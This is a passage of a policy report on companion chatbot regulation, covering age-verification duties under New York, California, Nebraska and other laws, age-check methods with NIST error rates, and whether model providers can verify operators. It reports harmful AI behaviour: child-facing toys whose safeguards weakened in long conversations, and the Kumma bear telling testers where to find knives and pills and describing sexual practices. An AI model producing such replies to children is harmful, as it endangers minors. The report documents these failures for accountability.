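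SB 1119, which became law on September 10, 2026, deletes those duties, according to the official digest reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 1119* (2026). Under the new law, an operator must either determine every user's age or protect everyone as a child. Harbor can no longer avoid responsibility by not knowing Ines's age. It must either check her age or give her and every adult the version built for children. New York's law words this choice differently but has much the same effect. Under another California law, AB 1043, apps will receive a user's age range from the phone or app store.

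From July 1, 2027, SB 1119 also requires an operator to complete a child-safety risk assessment before it offers a new or "substantially modified" companion chatbot. This is awkward for a company that rents its model. If the provider retires Theo's model and Harbor switches to its successor, Theo may start to behave differently even though Harbor hasn't changed his instructions. Harbor would have to decide whether Theo had been substantially modified, and might have to test a model whose training it knows very little about. The provider's test results would help, but Harbor's contract may not entitle it to them.

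Operators must also undergo independent audits, and the lead auditor certifies the results under penalty of perjury. The attorney general can demand a copy for cause. Certain public prosecutors can enforce the law, and a child who suffers actual harm, or the child's parent, can sue "the operator". In New York, by contrast, a family would need some other legal basis for a claim.

Most of the older state laws are looser about age. Tobey and colleagues report that these laws' protections for minors usually apply when the company offering the chatbot knows, or has reason to know, that a user is a minor. "Reason to know" is a stricter standard for companies than actual knowledge. Months of messages about homework and being grounded could give Harbor reason to know that Ines is a minor, even if nobody there had realized it.

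Colorado and Georgia go further and require the company to use "commercially reasonable" methods to estimate users' ages. Georgia requires this only where an estimate is proportionate to the risk that users will reach features that may generate sexually explicit content. A romance app would probably have to estimate ages there, but a language-practice companion might not. Connecticut forbids offering a companion chatbot to minors if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot is capable of certain harmful interactions, so the outcome depends on what the chatbot could do as well as what it has done.

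| Law | Company bound | When the protections for minors apply | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, Article 48 | Whoever provides the chatbot to a user | To every user, until a permitted check shows an adult | January 1, 2027 |
| California, SB 1119 | The operator | To every user, unless the operator determines ages | Risk assessments from July 1, 2027 |
| Colorado | The company offering the chatbot | After a commercially reasonable estimate of age | 2027 |
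| Georgia | The company offering the chatbot | As in Colorado, but only where proportionate to the sexual-content risk | 2027 |
| Nebraska | Whoever makes the chatbot available to the public | When the operator knows, or is reasonably certain, that the user is a minor | July 1, 2027 |

### Nebraska's shield for model developers

Nebraska's law explicitly addresses model suppliers. Nebraska's *Legislative Bill 525* (2026), which the governor approved on April 14, combines a law on farm data with a Conversational Artificial Intelligence Safety Act. That act defines an operator as a person who makes a conversational AI service available to the public. App stores and search engines don't become operators just by providing access to one.

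Under a later clause, the act "shall not create liability for the developer of an artificial intelligence model" when the violation comes from a system that "a third-party operator" developed. It seems clear enough that the state is meant to pursue Harbor if Harbor breaks the law with a rented model. But the sentence ends "to provide a conversational artificial intelligence service for such developer". Read literally, this describes an operator that builds a chatbot on the model developer's behalf, as a contractor would, whereas Harbor builds Theo for its own business.

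The odd ending, "for such developer", was already in the Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 1185* (2026), introduced in January as a separate bill. That bill referred to a system developed by "a third party", which the final law changed to "a third-party operator". The new wording fits companies like Harbor better but doesn't fix the ending. The clause also omits the word "Safety" from the act's name. A court would probably follow the clause's evident purpose, but clearer drafting would have given developers more certainty.

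The legislature also changed who counts as an operator. The January bill defined an operator as someone who "develops and makes available" a service. A company that bought a finished chatbot and put its own name on it could have argued that it was not an operator because it had developed nothing. The final law drops "develops and", which removes that argument. The change also broadens the definition for everyone, which gives model suppliers more reason to want legal protection.

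Providers have another defence in Nebraska if the developer shield fails. The act doesn't cover software "primarily designed and marketed for use by developers or researchers", which fairly describes an API. New York's Article 48 has neither the exclusion nor a developer shield, so a provider there must rely on the definition of an operator.

The shield also covers only liability created by the act itself, so it doesn't stop a family from suing the developer under ordinary product-liability law.

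### Suing the supplier

The leading example is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google in a federal court in Florida in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide after spending months talking to characters on Character.AI, the company's companion app.

Google didn't run the app. The founders had worked on language models at Google before starting the company. Google supplied the company with cloud computing, and in 2024 it licensed the company's technology and hired the founders back. Garcia argued that Google had helped make a component of a defective product and had knowingly helped the company put that product on the market.

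In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead, including those claims against Google. In product-liability law, the maker of a component can be liable if the component is defective, or if the maker took a substantial part in integrating it into a finished product and the integration made the product defective. Conway found that Garcia had alleged enough to proceed, but a judge assumes at that stage that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the ruling didn't establish that Google had done what Garcia described. In January 2026 the parties told the court they had agreed to settle, before any jury or appeals court had ruled on the theory.

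An ordinary API provider is in some ways closer to the harm than Google was, because its model produces each of Theo's replies as Ines reads them. But a company that sells the same model to thousands of customers on standard terms hasn't obviously taken a substantial part in designing any one app. A family would have a better argument if the provider's engineers had helped Harbor build Theo, or if the family could show that the model itself was defective, for example, that it readily encouraged self-harm regardless of the app's instructions.

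The claim of knowing assistance depends on what the provider knew. A provider that had found signs of many children on Harbor and kept serving it would have a weaker defence than one that had never looked. This gives providers a reason not to look, though one that looks and acts on what it finds has a much better defence than either. If Harbor promises to cover the provider's losses, the provider can recover only what Harbor is able to pay, which for a small start-up may be very little.

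The suits that eight states filed against OpenAI in October 2026 won't settle the supplier question. They concern ChatGPT, a first-party product.

### Federal law and other countries

Congress hasn't passed a companion chatbot law. The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would require age verification for AI chatbots and ban AI companions for minors. As introduced, it would apply to anyone who owns, operates or otherwise makes available a chatbot to people in the United States. The word "owns" might give a prosecutor a slightly stronger case against a model company than New York's "provides" does, but Harbor is still the natural target, because a model by itself isn't a chatbot the public can use.

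The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), the federal law already in force, protects the personal data of children under 13. It applies to operators of online services directed to children and to operators with actual knowledge that they are collecting a child's data. Ines is 15, so COPPA doesn't cover her. If she were 12, Harbor would have to get a parent's consent once it knew her age. Under the COPPA rule, an outside service that collects data directly from users of a children's site can also have duties if it knows the data comes from such a site. A model provider receives its text from Harbor's server rather than directly from users, so it looks more like a company working for Harbor.

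The Federal Trade Commission enforces COPPA. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies that offer companion-style chatbots to the public, including OpenAI and Character Technologies, to explain how the chatbots affect children and how the companies enforce age limits. The orders did not create a new duty for model suppliers.

Laws abroad also tend to make the app company responsible first. The United Kingdom's Online Safety Act, as passed in 2023, treats the entity that controls who can use a user-to-user service as its provider. Harbor decides who gets an account, so it would be the provider if the Act covers its service. The Act was written mainly for search engines and services where people share content with each other, so it fits poorly with a companion that only talks one to one.

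Since March 2026, Australia's industry codes have required age checks for companion chatbots that can produce sexual or self-harm material, and they too place the duty on the service the user reaches. The European Union's AI Act distinguishes the company that puts an AI system on the market from the company that supplies a general-purpose model. It requires the supplier to give technical documentation to companies like Harbor, but doesn't require either of them to check users' ages.

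### Objections to the new duties

Opponents of New York's law complain most about its breadth. The Business Council argued that it would "effectively ban minors" from increasingly essential online tools, as Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* reported. Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, made a similar argument about tutoring and coding assistants, according to Brinsa. The law bans certain features, and minors can still use a chatbot without them. That is a fair reply for a homework tool that doesn't need flattery, but it is less convincing for the memory rule. The Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that studies data protection, gives the example of a child who mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a candy bar. The chatbot might not be allowed to use the earlier message to warn the child.

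The Forum also asks whether a single bad reply could break the law, since the definition covers what a chatbot does "at any point" in an interaction. An operator could answer that Article 48 restricts "design features", and that one stray sentence from a model isn't one. This argument matters a great deal to Harbor because it can write Theo's instructions and filter his replies but can't retrain the model that produces them.

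*NY Bars AI Chatbots From Using Emotional Tactics With Kids* (Atkins, 2026) reported the day after the signing that business groups have called the law unconstitutionally vague. They have a point about the wording, because the text doesn't define "flattery" or "personal opinions", and it is unclear whether a chatbot that tells a child "I'm proud of you" violates the law. The attorney general can clarify some of this through rules.

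The wider free-speech question is open. In the *Garcia* case, Conway wasn't prepared to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech at that stage, but this was an early ruling by one trial judge. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires age verification on pornographic websites. That decision helps New York defend its rule on sexually explicit material, but is much less help in defending a rule that makes adults prove their age before a chatbot may give an opinion.

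Age checks reduce adults' privacy. Every adult in New York who wants to keep Theo must go through one, for an app they may not want anyone to know they use. The duty to delete the information and the option to prove age without government identification reduce the risk, but adults have to trust Harbor and its vendor to delete it. Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), a fact sheet supporting the bill, presents the restrictions as a way to protect children from simulated companionship and to hold companies accountable. Without a check on everyone, an operator could avoid those restrictions as Harbor did with Ines, by accepting whatever birth date she typed.

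In California the dispute was more about cost. The California State Assembly's *SB 1119*, a committee analysis, records that the American Innovators Network thought the bill would burden start-ups disproportionately, that the state's Chamber of Commerce found it too prescriptive, and that the trade group TechNet worried about overlap with SB 243. The final law removes some of that overlap by deleting SB 243's separate duties towards known minors. The complaint about start-ups is harder to dismiss, because companies that rent a model are often small, and an audit isn't much cheaper for an app with few users.

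Differences between state laws add to the expense. Legislators introduced nearly 100 chatbot bills in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). Harbor could find out where each user is and apply that state's rules, or follow the strictest rules everywhere and check all its users. The second option is simpler to run but would extend New York's age check to adults in states that don't require one.

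## How companion apps check ages themselves

Harbor asked Ines for her birth date and accepted her answer. It could have used stronger methods at sign-up, at the first payment or whenever a user asked for adult features. Rescorla and colleagues find that no method is good enough to use alone, because each is either inaccurate or unavailable to many of the people who would have to use it.

| Method | What the user provides | What the operator learns | Who keeps what | Cost to the user | Usual failure |
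|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | A typed birth date | The claimed age | The operator keeps the date | A few seconds | The user lies |
| App-store rating | Nothing | Nothing about the individual | The store keeps the age on the account | None | The store doesn't enforce the rating |
| Payment card | Card details or a store purchase | That somebody paid | The payment company or store keeps the card details | The price, and a line on a statement | A minor pays, or an adult pays for them |
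| Face estimation | A selfie or short video | Usually yes or no | Most vendors say they delete the image | Under a minute, and a picture of their face | Errors near the age limit |
| Identity document | A photo of the document, usually with a selfie | Yes or no, or a birth date | The vendor or operator may keep images for a time | A few minutes, and their legal identity | The user has no document, or borrows one |
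| Reusable credential | A proof from an app on their phone | Yes or no | The user keeps the credential | Set-up once, then seconds | The user has no credential, or borrows a phone |

### Birth dates, store ratings and payment cards

In October 2025 eSafety required four companion services, Character.AI, Chai, Nomi and Chub AI, to explain how they had protected children from July to September. The services relied on app-store ratings, users' self-declared ages or both, and the regulator found that none had robust age assurance. It had already called relying only on ages stated at sign-up "flawed and inadequate".

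A birth-date field still catches minors who answer honestly, and it costs almost nothing. An adult has little reason to claim to be 15, so Harbor can usually believe a user who does. Harbor can also make lying slightly harder by not showing the age limit next to the field and by refusing a second date from someone it has just turned away, though neither step would have stopped Ines, who lied the first time.

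An app-store rating gives the operator no information about who downloads the app. The store assigns the rating based on the operator's description of the content. During the months eSafety examined, Apple checked ages against the rating only on devices with parental controls switched on. Apple announced stricter checks for adult apps in Australia in February 2026. An Australian industry code gave app stores until September 9 to assess their risks and work out what they had to do. App stores can't control access through a website, so if Harbor had a web version, it would need a separate age check there.

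A payment alone doesn't prove that a user is an adult. In Britain, where lenders issue credit cards only to adults, a credit card is fairly good evidence that its holder is over 18, but teenagers can have debit and prepaid cards. If Harbor sells its subscription through an app store, it never sees the card. The store reports only that the subscription is active, and the money may have come from a gift card. Rescorla and colleagues also point out that an adult can let a minor use their card.

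A paywall probably reduces the number of minors, because many of them can't or won't pay. A parent may also notice the charge. Ines's mother might ask about a monthly payment to Harbor, whereas she would never see a false birth date. But if a parent pays for the subscription without asking what it is, Harbor learns nothing about the user's age from the payment.

### What face estimation can and cannot do

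Face estimation is the only widely available method that produces evidence of age without documents or records. The Age Check Certification Scheme, a British certification company, examined this method in a trial funded by the Australian government (*Age Assurance Technology Trial Part D*, 2025). Most vendors in the trial kept no picture once the model had estimated the user's age, and some ran the model on the user's device, so the picture never had to leave it. A check typically took 40 seconds or less.

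Average accuracy was good in the trial, which ran more than 27,000 facial tests on products from 13 vendors. The best products missed the true age by 1.3 to 1.5 years on average. But average error is a poor guide to how well a product can check whether someone is 18, because it gives the same weight to mistaking a 17-year-old for an 18-year-old as to mistaking a 40-year-old for a 41-year-old.

According to the trial, most systems also reached a true positive rate of at least 92% at the 18+ limit when the estimated age was 19 or more. A true positive is an adult whom the system correctly accepts, so this rate doesn't show how many 17-year-olds were also accepted. The trade publication Biometric Update reported that the trial put the "grey zone" of higher uncertainty at two to three years on either side of an age limit, so a cut-off of 19 is well inside it.

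The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) measures how many minors pass age checks. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) describes a continuing test in which developers submit algorithms and NIST runs them on government photographs of people whose ages it knows. One set contains 1,054,704 immigration office portraits of 802,332 people.

For each age, NIST records how often an algorithm judges the person to be at least 25, or at least 28. These pass marks are higher than the legal limit, and the gap between the two is called the buffer age. With a limit of 18 and a pass mark of 25, the buffer is seven years. A user who looks younger than 25 has to prove their age in another way, just as young-looking customers in British shops are asked for identification when they buy alcohol.

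The table shows what share of people at each age two algorithms passed in the August 2025 edition. Regula's algorithm was among the best of the 33 tested. Ondato's newer entry had the median result for 17-year-olds at a pass mark of 25.

| True age | Regula, pass mark 25 | Regula, pass mark 28 | Ondato, pass mark 25 | Ondato, pass mark 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 1.5% | 0.3% |
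| 16 | 1.2% | 0.4% | 4.7% | 1.0% |
| 17 | 2.4% | 0.5% | 7.8% | 1.8% |
| 18 | 4.0% | 0.8% | 10.7% | 2.1% |
| 20 | 12.0% | 3.1% | 24.8% | 6.8% |

Suppose 1,000 people aged 17 and 1,000 aged 18 try to join Harbor, which uses Regula's algorithm with a pass mark of 25. At these rates, 24 of the minors get in and 960 of the adults have to prove their age another way. Raising the pass mark to 28 lets in only five minors, but 992 of the adults then have to prove their age another way.

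The buffer keeps minors out mainly by sending almost all young people to a document check. This would affect few users of a gardening site with a middle-aged audience, but a companion app with many users between 18 and 24 would have to check documents for most of them after they take a selfie. Many 24-year-olds fail a pass mark of 25. Biometric Update's *Beyond accuracy* calculates that, on average across the algorithms, only about 51% of 24-year-old women from Eastern Europe passed.

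Error rates also vary by sex and birthplace. In the August 2025 edition, Hanaoka and colleagues found that most algorithms let through more girls than boys. With the threshold set at 25, the newest entry from Yoti, a large British vendor, passed 5.6% of girls aged 14 to 17 and 0.8% of boys. One Innovatrics algorithm passed 17% of 17-year-old girls born in East Africa and almost no boys of that age born in Eastern Europe. A single error rate for the whole user base would not show these differences, and Harbor would have to know where its users come from to predict its own error rate.

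The best algorithms have improved since then. NIST updated its results on November 6, 2026, and Biometric Update's *NIST age estimation results show why rankings change by use case* compared up to 61 algorithms. On airport photographs, which vary more in lighting and head angle, Intellicheck's algorithm passed 0.2% of underage males and 0.3% of underage females with a pass mark of 25. Shufti's new entry passed 13.8% of underage females. Only one algorithm, from Idemia, passed less than 1% of underage people of each sex on every type of photograph, at the pass marks for age limits of both 18 and 21. These rates combine minors of different ages, and the 2025 figures suggest that the rate for 17-year-olds alone would be higher.

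Vendors' own figures can be even lower. Biometric Update reports that, in Yoti's tests on its own selfies, raising the pass mark from 21 to 25 cut the share of 14- to 17-year-olds who passed from 1.10% to 0.04%. The rates NIST measured for Yoti in 2025 were at least 20 times as high as 0.04%, though the versions differed. Yoti trains its models mainly on close-cropped selfies and argues that results are comparable only when the pictures are similar. This objection is partly valid because Harbor would also be using phone selfies, but a vendor that tests its own product on its own pictures isn't an independent source. It would be wise for an operator to ask for an outside test on selfies before relying on the 0.04%.

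NIST's evaluation uses one stored photograph at a time and leaves out make-up, disguises and repeated attempts. If each try gave a 17-year-old an independent 7.8% chance of passing, five tries would give about a 33% chance of passing at least once. The real figure is probably lower, because the same face tends to get similar estimates. eSafety found that some large social media services let children who had declared themselves under 16 repeat a check until it put them over the age limit, according to Biometric Update's *Social media giants not properly following Australia age check rules, says eSafety*.

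A user can also try to fool the camera. Vendors in the Australian trial were working on defences against printed photographs, masks and deepfake video fed directly into the software. Rescorla and colleagues consider such video a bigger problem on desktop computers than on phones, because a desktop user can install software that bypasses the camera.

### Documents and reusable credentials

A genuine passport can show whether a user is 17 years and 11 months old or has just turned 18, which no face estimate can do reliably. The age-check vendor reads the birth date from the document, looks for signs of forgery, and usually compares the document's photo with a new selfie. The comparison is meant to stop Ines from simply photographing her mother's driving licence, so she would need a convincing fake or an adult willing to do the check for her. Rescorla and colleagues note that many methods fail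 when an adult helps, and that preventing this would require checking the user's face or another biometric every time.

Many people don't have a government ID, and minors are especially likely to lack one. An adults-only app that requires ID correctly rejects minors who have none, but it also wrongly rejects adults who have none. A 13+ companion app has a harder job because it would need ID from teenagers, who often don't have it. The review expects a parent's declaration or consent to be the most practical option in many such cases, though it warns that operators can rarely confirm that the consenting adult is the parent.

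The main drawback for users is the loss of privacy, because the vendor gets their legal name, photograph and document number. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord disclosed that an attack involving one of its customer-service suppliers might have exposed identity photos that about 70,000 users had submitted in age-related appeals. A similar breach at a companion app could expose customers' identities and the fact that they used the app.

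Reusable credentials reduce that risk. A government or bank checks someone's age once and issues a credential, which they keep in a wallet app on their phone. When Harbor asks whether the user is over 18, the wallet supplies a proof that Harbor can check. The most private versions use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving a statement without disclosing anything else. Harbor learns that the user is an adult but not who they are, and the issuer doesn't learn that the user wanted to use Harbor.

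Rescorla and colleagues rate this design among the most private, but few people can use it yet. It also doesn't help everyone who lacks documents, because the issuer still needs reliable evidence of age. The Australian trial found face estimation unsuitable for issuing credentials because it produces a probability, not a fixed fact that an issuer can vouch for. A teenager who borrows an unlocked phone may also be able to use its owner's credential.

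### What companion apps have actually done

The four services that answered eSafety use a mixture of models. eSafety asked each one how many were its own and how many came from elsewhere. The percentages below are shares of models, not messages, so a model that handles nearly all the chats counts the same as one that handles very few. They also don't separate models an operator reaches through another company's API from models it downloaded and runs itself.

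| App | Its own models | Models from elsewhere | Action against users below its minimum age, July–September 2025 | Change in Australia since |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | 33% | 67% | Ban or suspension | Age checks; no chat for under-18s |
| Chai | 44% | 56% | None | No free chat |
| Nomi | 17% | 83% | Ban or suspension | Promised further age assurance |
| Chub AI | None | 100%, from community developers | Ban or suspension | Withdrew from the country |

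A companion app's proprietary model can still depend on another company. Nomi told eSafety that it does no initial training, so its proprietary model must have started from someone else's. Chai said an outside partner hosts one of its proprietary models and runs the safety mechanisms for it. All four services had weak age gates, so the weakness doesn't appear to depend on a service's mix of proprietary and outside models. eSafety holds the service responsible for filtering prompts and replies wherever the model came from.

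Character.AI is by far the most popular of the four with Australian children. Among those aged 10 to 17, 5% had used it, compared with 1% for Chai. It used to run a separate version for users under 18, with stricter filters, fewer characters and a notice after an hour's use. It had no robust age check, so a teenager who claimed to be an adult could use the adult version. In October 2025 the company announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by late November. It also said it would check ages with its own prediction model and outside vendors, including Persona, which offers facial age estimation and document checks. According to eSafety, the changes took effect for Australian users in early 2026.

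That decision made Character.AI's age check matter more. A teenager whom the company mistakes for an adult used to get looser filters, but now gets a product the company has decided no teenager should have. Minors also have more reason to lie about their age, since they can no longer chat if they answer honestly.

TechIntelPro's *CHAI AI to Implement Native Age Verification Using Apple and Google APIs* (2026), based on a company press release from March, describes Chai's plan to add age information from Apple's and Google's interfaces to its existing store rating and age self-declaration. Users wouldn't have to send documents to Chai. Where Apple and Google don't offer these interfaces, Chai said it might require a subscription instead.

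Chai told eSafety that it had stopped offering free access in Australia as of March 8, the day before most of the country's new codes took effect. The press release calls a subscription an "alternative verification method", but payment is weak evidence of age, for the reasons already given. An operator that replaces a free service with a paid one also has a commercial interest in calling the change a safety measure.

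Chai and Chub AI both let users switch sexual or other "not safe for work" material on and off. That switch would have been a natural place for a proper age check, because users who never touched the switch would not have had to go through the check. Before withdrawing from Australia, Chub AI responded to the country's restrictions by showing some users there this message: "By law, some content is restricted in your country. Please use a VPN". A VPN can make a user appear to be in another country, so Chub AI was telling users how to get round its own block.

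Replika, one of the oldest companion apps, used OpenAI's GPT-3 in its earlier years and later moved to models that its maker, Luka, adapted and ran itself. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data. The app asked new users for a name, an email address and a gender, but not an age, and it had no way to block users who said they were minors.

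The Garante fined Luka €5 million in April 2025. It found that the company had no age check in February 2023, although it claimed to exclude minors, and that the system it added later was still deficient in several respects. The authority also faulted Luka for its privacy notice and for failing to identify a legal basis for using people's data, so the fine was not for the missing age check alone. The case shows that a regulator can act against a companion app under ordinary data protection law, without a statute on chatbots.

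### Tests from outside

Regulators rely heavily on what companies tell them, so independent tests are a useful check. In April 2025 Common Sense Media published tests of Character.AI, Nomi and Replika that it had run with a Stanford laboratory. Testers posed as teenagers and found the age gates easy to get around, including those on Nomi and Replika, which were supposed to be for adults only.

In another test, adult researchers from two advocacy groups, ParentsTogether Action and the Heat Initiative, spent 50 hours in 2025 talking to Character.AI characters through accounts registered to children. They logged 669 interactions that they classed as harmful, about one every four and a half minutes. The groups campaign against such products and chose their own definition of harm, so another team might well have counted fewer. Character.AI already had the right age band for these accounts, so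 a better age check wouldn't have changed the replies.

Shortly before Australia's March 2026 deadline, Reuters reviewed a wider range of services, the 50 most popular text-based AI products, according to iTnews' *Australia says it may go after app stores, search engines*. It prompted the products for restricted content, read their policies and questioned the companies. Nine had introduced or announced age assurance. Another 11 filtered the content for everyone or planned to block Australians, which would also comply. The remaining 30 had taken no apparent steps.

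Several companion apps, including Candy AI, Kindroid and Nomi, told Reuters that they planned to comply but gave no details. Reuters counted announcements as well as working systems and didn't try to pass the age checks, so fewer than nine services may have had effective ones.

### Why operators choose weak checks

An app that checks new users' ages has to pay for the checks when most of those users haven't paid anything. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a vendor charges Harbor 50 cents a check. Checking 10,000 new users would cost $5,000. If 3% of them subscribe at $10 a month, Harbor takes in $3,000 in the first month, before paying the app store's commission and the model provider. Checking only the subscribers would cost $150 but miss the free users, who probably include most of the minors.

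Some users will also leave when an app they have just downloaded asks for a selfie or a passport. Companion apps don't generally publish how many, so Harbor would have to guess, but it knows that some would go to a rival that asks only for a birth date. Adults who want to keep a romance private have a particular reason to leave, and so do minors. Losing minors also lowers the user numbers that a start-up shows its investors.

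Staffing also affects how apps can check ages. Nomi told eSafety that it had seven employees, none of them dedicated to safety. Chai had the equivalent of 6.5 people on safety work, and Character.AI had 37. A company of seven can buy a face check from a vendor, but someone still has to set the pass mark and respond to adults who are wrongly rejected. Collecting documents also gives a small company sensitive data to protect. Asking only for a birth date avoids nearly all of this work.

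Pressure to check ages now comes mostly from regulators. Australia can fine a service up to A$49.5 million, and iTnews reports that its regulator, eSafety, was prepared to act through search engines and app stores against services that didn't comply. For a small foreign company, removal from Apple's store may be a more credible threat than a fine. From January 1, 2027, companies won't be able to use a user's false birth date as a defence under New York's law. Families have also sued Character.AI for wrongful death, and such suits are expensive even when they settle.

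Pressure on companion apps doesn't always lead to better age checks, as when Chub AI left Australia and Chai started charging users there. Small operators that want to stay in a market may find the age information on a user's phone attractive because Apple or Google already holds it, so they don't have to collect users' passports.

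## Whether a provider can confirm that an operator keeps minors out

Suppose Harbor replaces its birth-date field with a face check from a good vendor, and Ines fails it. The model provider sees no change, except perhaps slightly less traffic. The requests it receives would look the same if Harbor had only pretended to install the check. To find out whether Harbor installed it, the provider must either rely on Harbor's statement (an operator attestation) or investigate.

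Harbor could be vouching for any of three claims, and each needs different evidence:

- **The gate exists.** Harbor makes new users take a selfie before they can chat.
- **The gate works.** Few minors get past it.
- **This user passed it.** The person whose message has just arrived went through the check, and the result was "adult".

Harbor may have an age check that stops nobody, or an excellent one that it introduced last month and never applied to existing accounts, including Ines's.

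### What operators declare when they open an account

Most providers ask new customers very little. The U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, tried to sign up as a developer with five of them for a report it published in March 2026. According to Landymore, in *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for just basic information such as an email address and a credit card. Only Anthropic asked how the testers intended to use its models and whether the product was meant for minors. On three of the platforms, the testers then built a chatbot that simulated an AI teddy bear, in less than 15 minutes each time.

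The testers signed up openly as "PIRG AI Toy Inc.", according to Gadget Review's *20+ "Kids" Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*, and at most of the companies the only other step was to tick a box accepting the terms. The testers stopped once they had access and a working chatbot, so the test doesn't show whether a provider would have looked more closely at a toy with thousands of users.

When Harbor ticks that box, it promises to follow the provider's rules. It doesn't state whether it has an age gate, which method it uses or how many minors get through, and it supplies no evidence. Anthropic's question is closer to a real attestation, but Harbor could honestly answer that its 18+ romance app isn't for minors and still mislead. Asking what stops minors from using the product would be more useful, because Harbor would have to describe its birth-date field.

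Even an attestation without evidence has some value. If Harbor's answer turns out to be false, the provider has a simple reason to close the account and can show a court that it asked.

### Ways of checking, and what each can prove

A provider that wants more than Harbor's word has several options.

| Way of checking | Does the gate exist? | Does it work? | Did this user pass it? |
|---|---|---|---|
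| Reading the app and its store page | Shows only what the operator claims | No evidence | No evidence |
| Opening test accounts | Yes, on that day and in that place | Can reveal failures; proving success takes many tests | No evidence |
| Records from the age-check vendor | Yes | Partly, alongside an independent accuracy test | Only if someone can match the records to the request |
| Auditing the operator | Yes | Yes, if the auditor tests it | Yes, for the accounts the auditor samples |
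| Sampling traffic | No evidence | Can suggest that it fails | No evidence |
| Complaints | Sometimes | Can reveal individual failures | Occasionally, for the user concerned |

**Reading the app** takes almost no effort and works well for products that openly target children. Anyone can see that Curio, a toymaker, sells its talking rocket for ages 3 to 12. But the 18+ label on Harbor's store page is based on Harbor's own description, so the provider learns nothing new from it. The provider must also know which page to read, since an API key identifies a paying customer, who may sell several apps or trade under another name.

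Even an apparent breach can be hard to confirm from outside. Google bars operators from using the Gemini API in products for minors, but Landymore reports that PIRG found at least five AI toys whose sellers claimed to use Gemini. Those terms exclude direct use of Google Cloud services, so a toymaker that buys Gemini through Google Cloud may be under a different contract. Some of the sellers' claims may also be untrue. Google could check this against its customer records, which parents can't see.

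**Test accounts** provide better evidence. A tester enters a 15-year-old's birth date, sees whether Harbor refuses, and then tries again with a false adult birth date. This would have exposed the weakness of Harbor's original age gate in a couple of minutes. The result applies only to the place where the tester appears to be, because Harbor might check ages only in New York.

A face check is much harder to test this way. Adult testers can't measure how many minors it lets through, so the provider would need teenagers, their parents' consent and a lot of attempts. If 20 different 17-year-olds tried and the check rejected them all, the true pass rate could still be almost 14%, at the 95% confidence level. Showing that it is below 1% would take about 300 attempts without a single pass. A provider is unlikely to do that for each small customer. It could instead look up the NIST results for the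 vendor's algorithm, if Harbor disclosed which algorithm and pass mark it used.

If Harbor openly accepts teenagers, the provider needs to test its protections for them as well as its age check, and those tests need to be long. KERO's *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* reports that in tests for PIRG's 2026 toy report, the safeguards on the Alilo Smart AI Bunny began to weaken after about 20 minutes, and those on the GoLabs AI Panda after 30 to 40. Both toys would probably have passed a five-minute test. An evaluation by korabench of AI apps that children use similarly found that conversations revealed risks that weren't visible in an app's design. In its sample, companion and assistant apps handled conversations less safely than apps built for school.

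**The age-check vendor's records** can show whether Harbor actually uses the gate. If Harbor opened 10,000 accounts last month and its vendor ran 4,000 checks, at least 6,000 accounts opened without one. But the vendor works for Harbor, so the provider would normally need Harbor's permission to see these figures. The provider also couldn't re-examine many individual results, because the selfies behind them would usually be gone. To connect a result to a particular message, someone would have to match the vendor's record to a Harbor account and that account to a request.

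**An audit** could combine all these methods. An auditor with access to Harbor's systems could pick 200 active accounts, trace each one to an age check and find out what happened to accounts created before the age gate was introduced. This is the only method in the table that could support all three claims, although for the third it would show only that somebody passed the check on that account, possibly an adult doing it for a teenager.

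Anthropic and OpenAI both reserve the right to audit operators that serve minors, and eventually to suspend those that don't comply. But neither company says in its guidance who does the audits, which records the operator must produce or how often audits happen. Neither describes a completed audit there or promises to publish the results, so an operator's users can't tell from the guidance whether anyone has ever checked its age gate.

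California's new law may soon give providers a cheaper option. It requires an independent audit, and a provider could deny access to its model unless it receives a copy.

**Sampling traffic** means reading some of the requests that operators send. The provider can't see Harbor's gate this way, but many messages about homework and being grounded would suggest that the gate is failing. Finding none would prove much less, because Harbor chooses what to include in each request. (Software can do this reading at scale, with problems of its own.)

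A provider may learn more from the system prompt than from the messages. According to KERO, the two toys that failed PIRG's 2026 tests initially responded as they would to a child, then lost that context. This suggests the toymakers had put the child's age, or at least the intended audience, into their instructions to the model. A provider could search system prompts for such descriptions without guessing anyone's age, but the search would miss Harbor, whose instructions describe an adult.

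**Complaints** require little of the provider and can be very specific. If Ines's mother sent the provider screenshots, it would know that at least one minor had got in. But she would first have to find out which company's model was behind Theo. PIRG had trouble determining this for the toys it tested in 2025. Curio named OpenAI and Perplexity only in the fine print, as companies that might receive a child's information, and the maker of a robot called Miko 3 didn't make this clear on its product page or packaging.

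### What happened to FoloToy

In response to a complaint, OpenAI suspended FoloToy, a Singapore company that sells a $99 talking teddy bear called Kumma. The bear ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o unless its owner chose another model through a web portal. Kumma is a toy rather than a companion app, but OpenAI is still the provider and FoloToy the operator. It is an easier case than Harbor because a provider can suspect that children use a teddy bear without checking anyone's age.

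For U.S. PIRG Education Fund's *TOYLAND REPORT 2025* (2025), researchers bought four AI toys and managed to test three. They asked about dangerous household objects, drugs, sex and violence, in brief exchanges and in conversations of up to an hour. One toy, Kumma, which ran on GPT-4o, told them where to find knives, pills and matches. In longer conversations it explained sexual practices in detail and brought up some of them itself. The researchers were adults who kept pressing the subject, and PIRG accepts that a child might be unlikely to start such a conversation.

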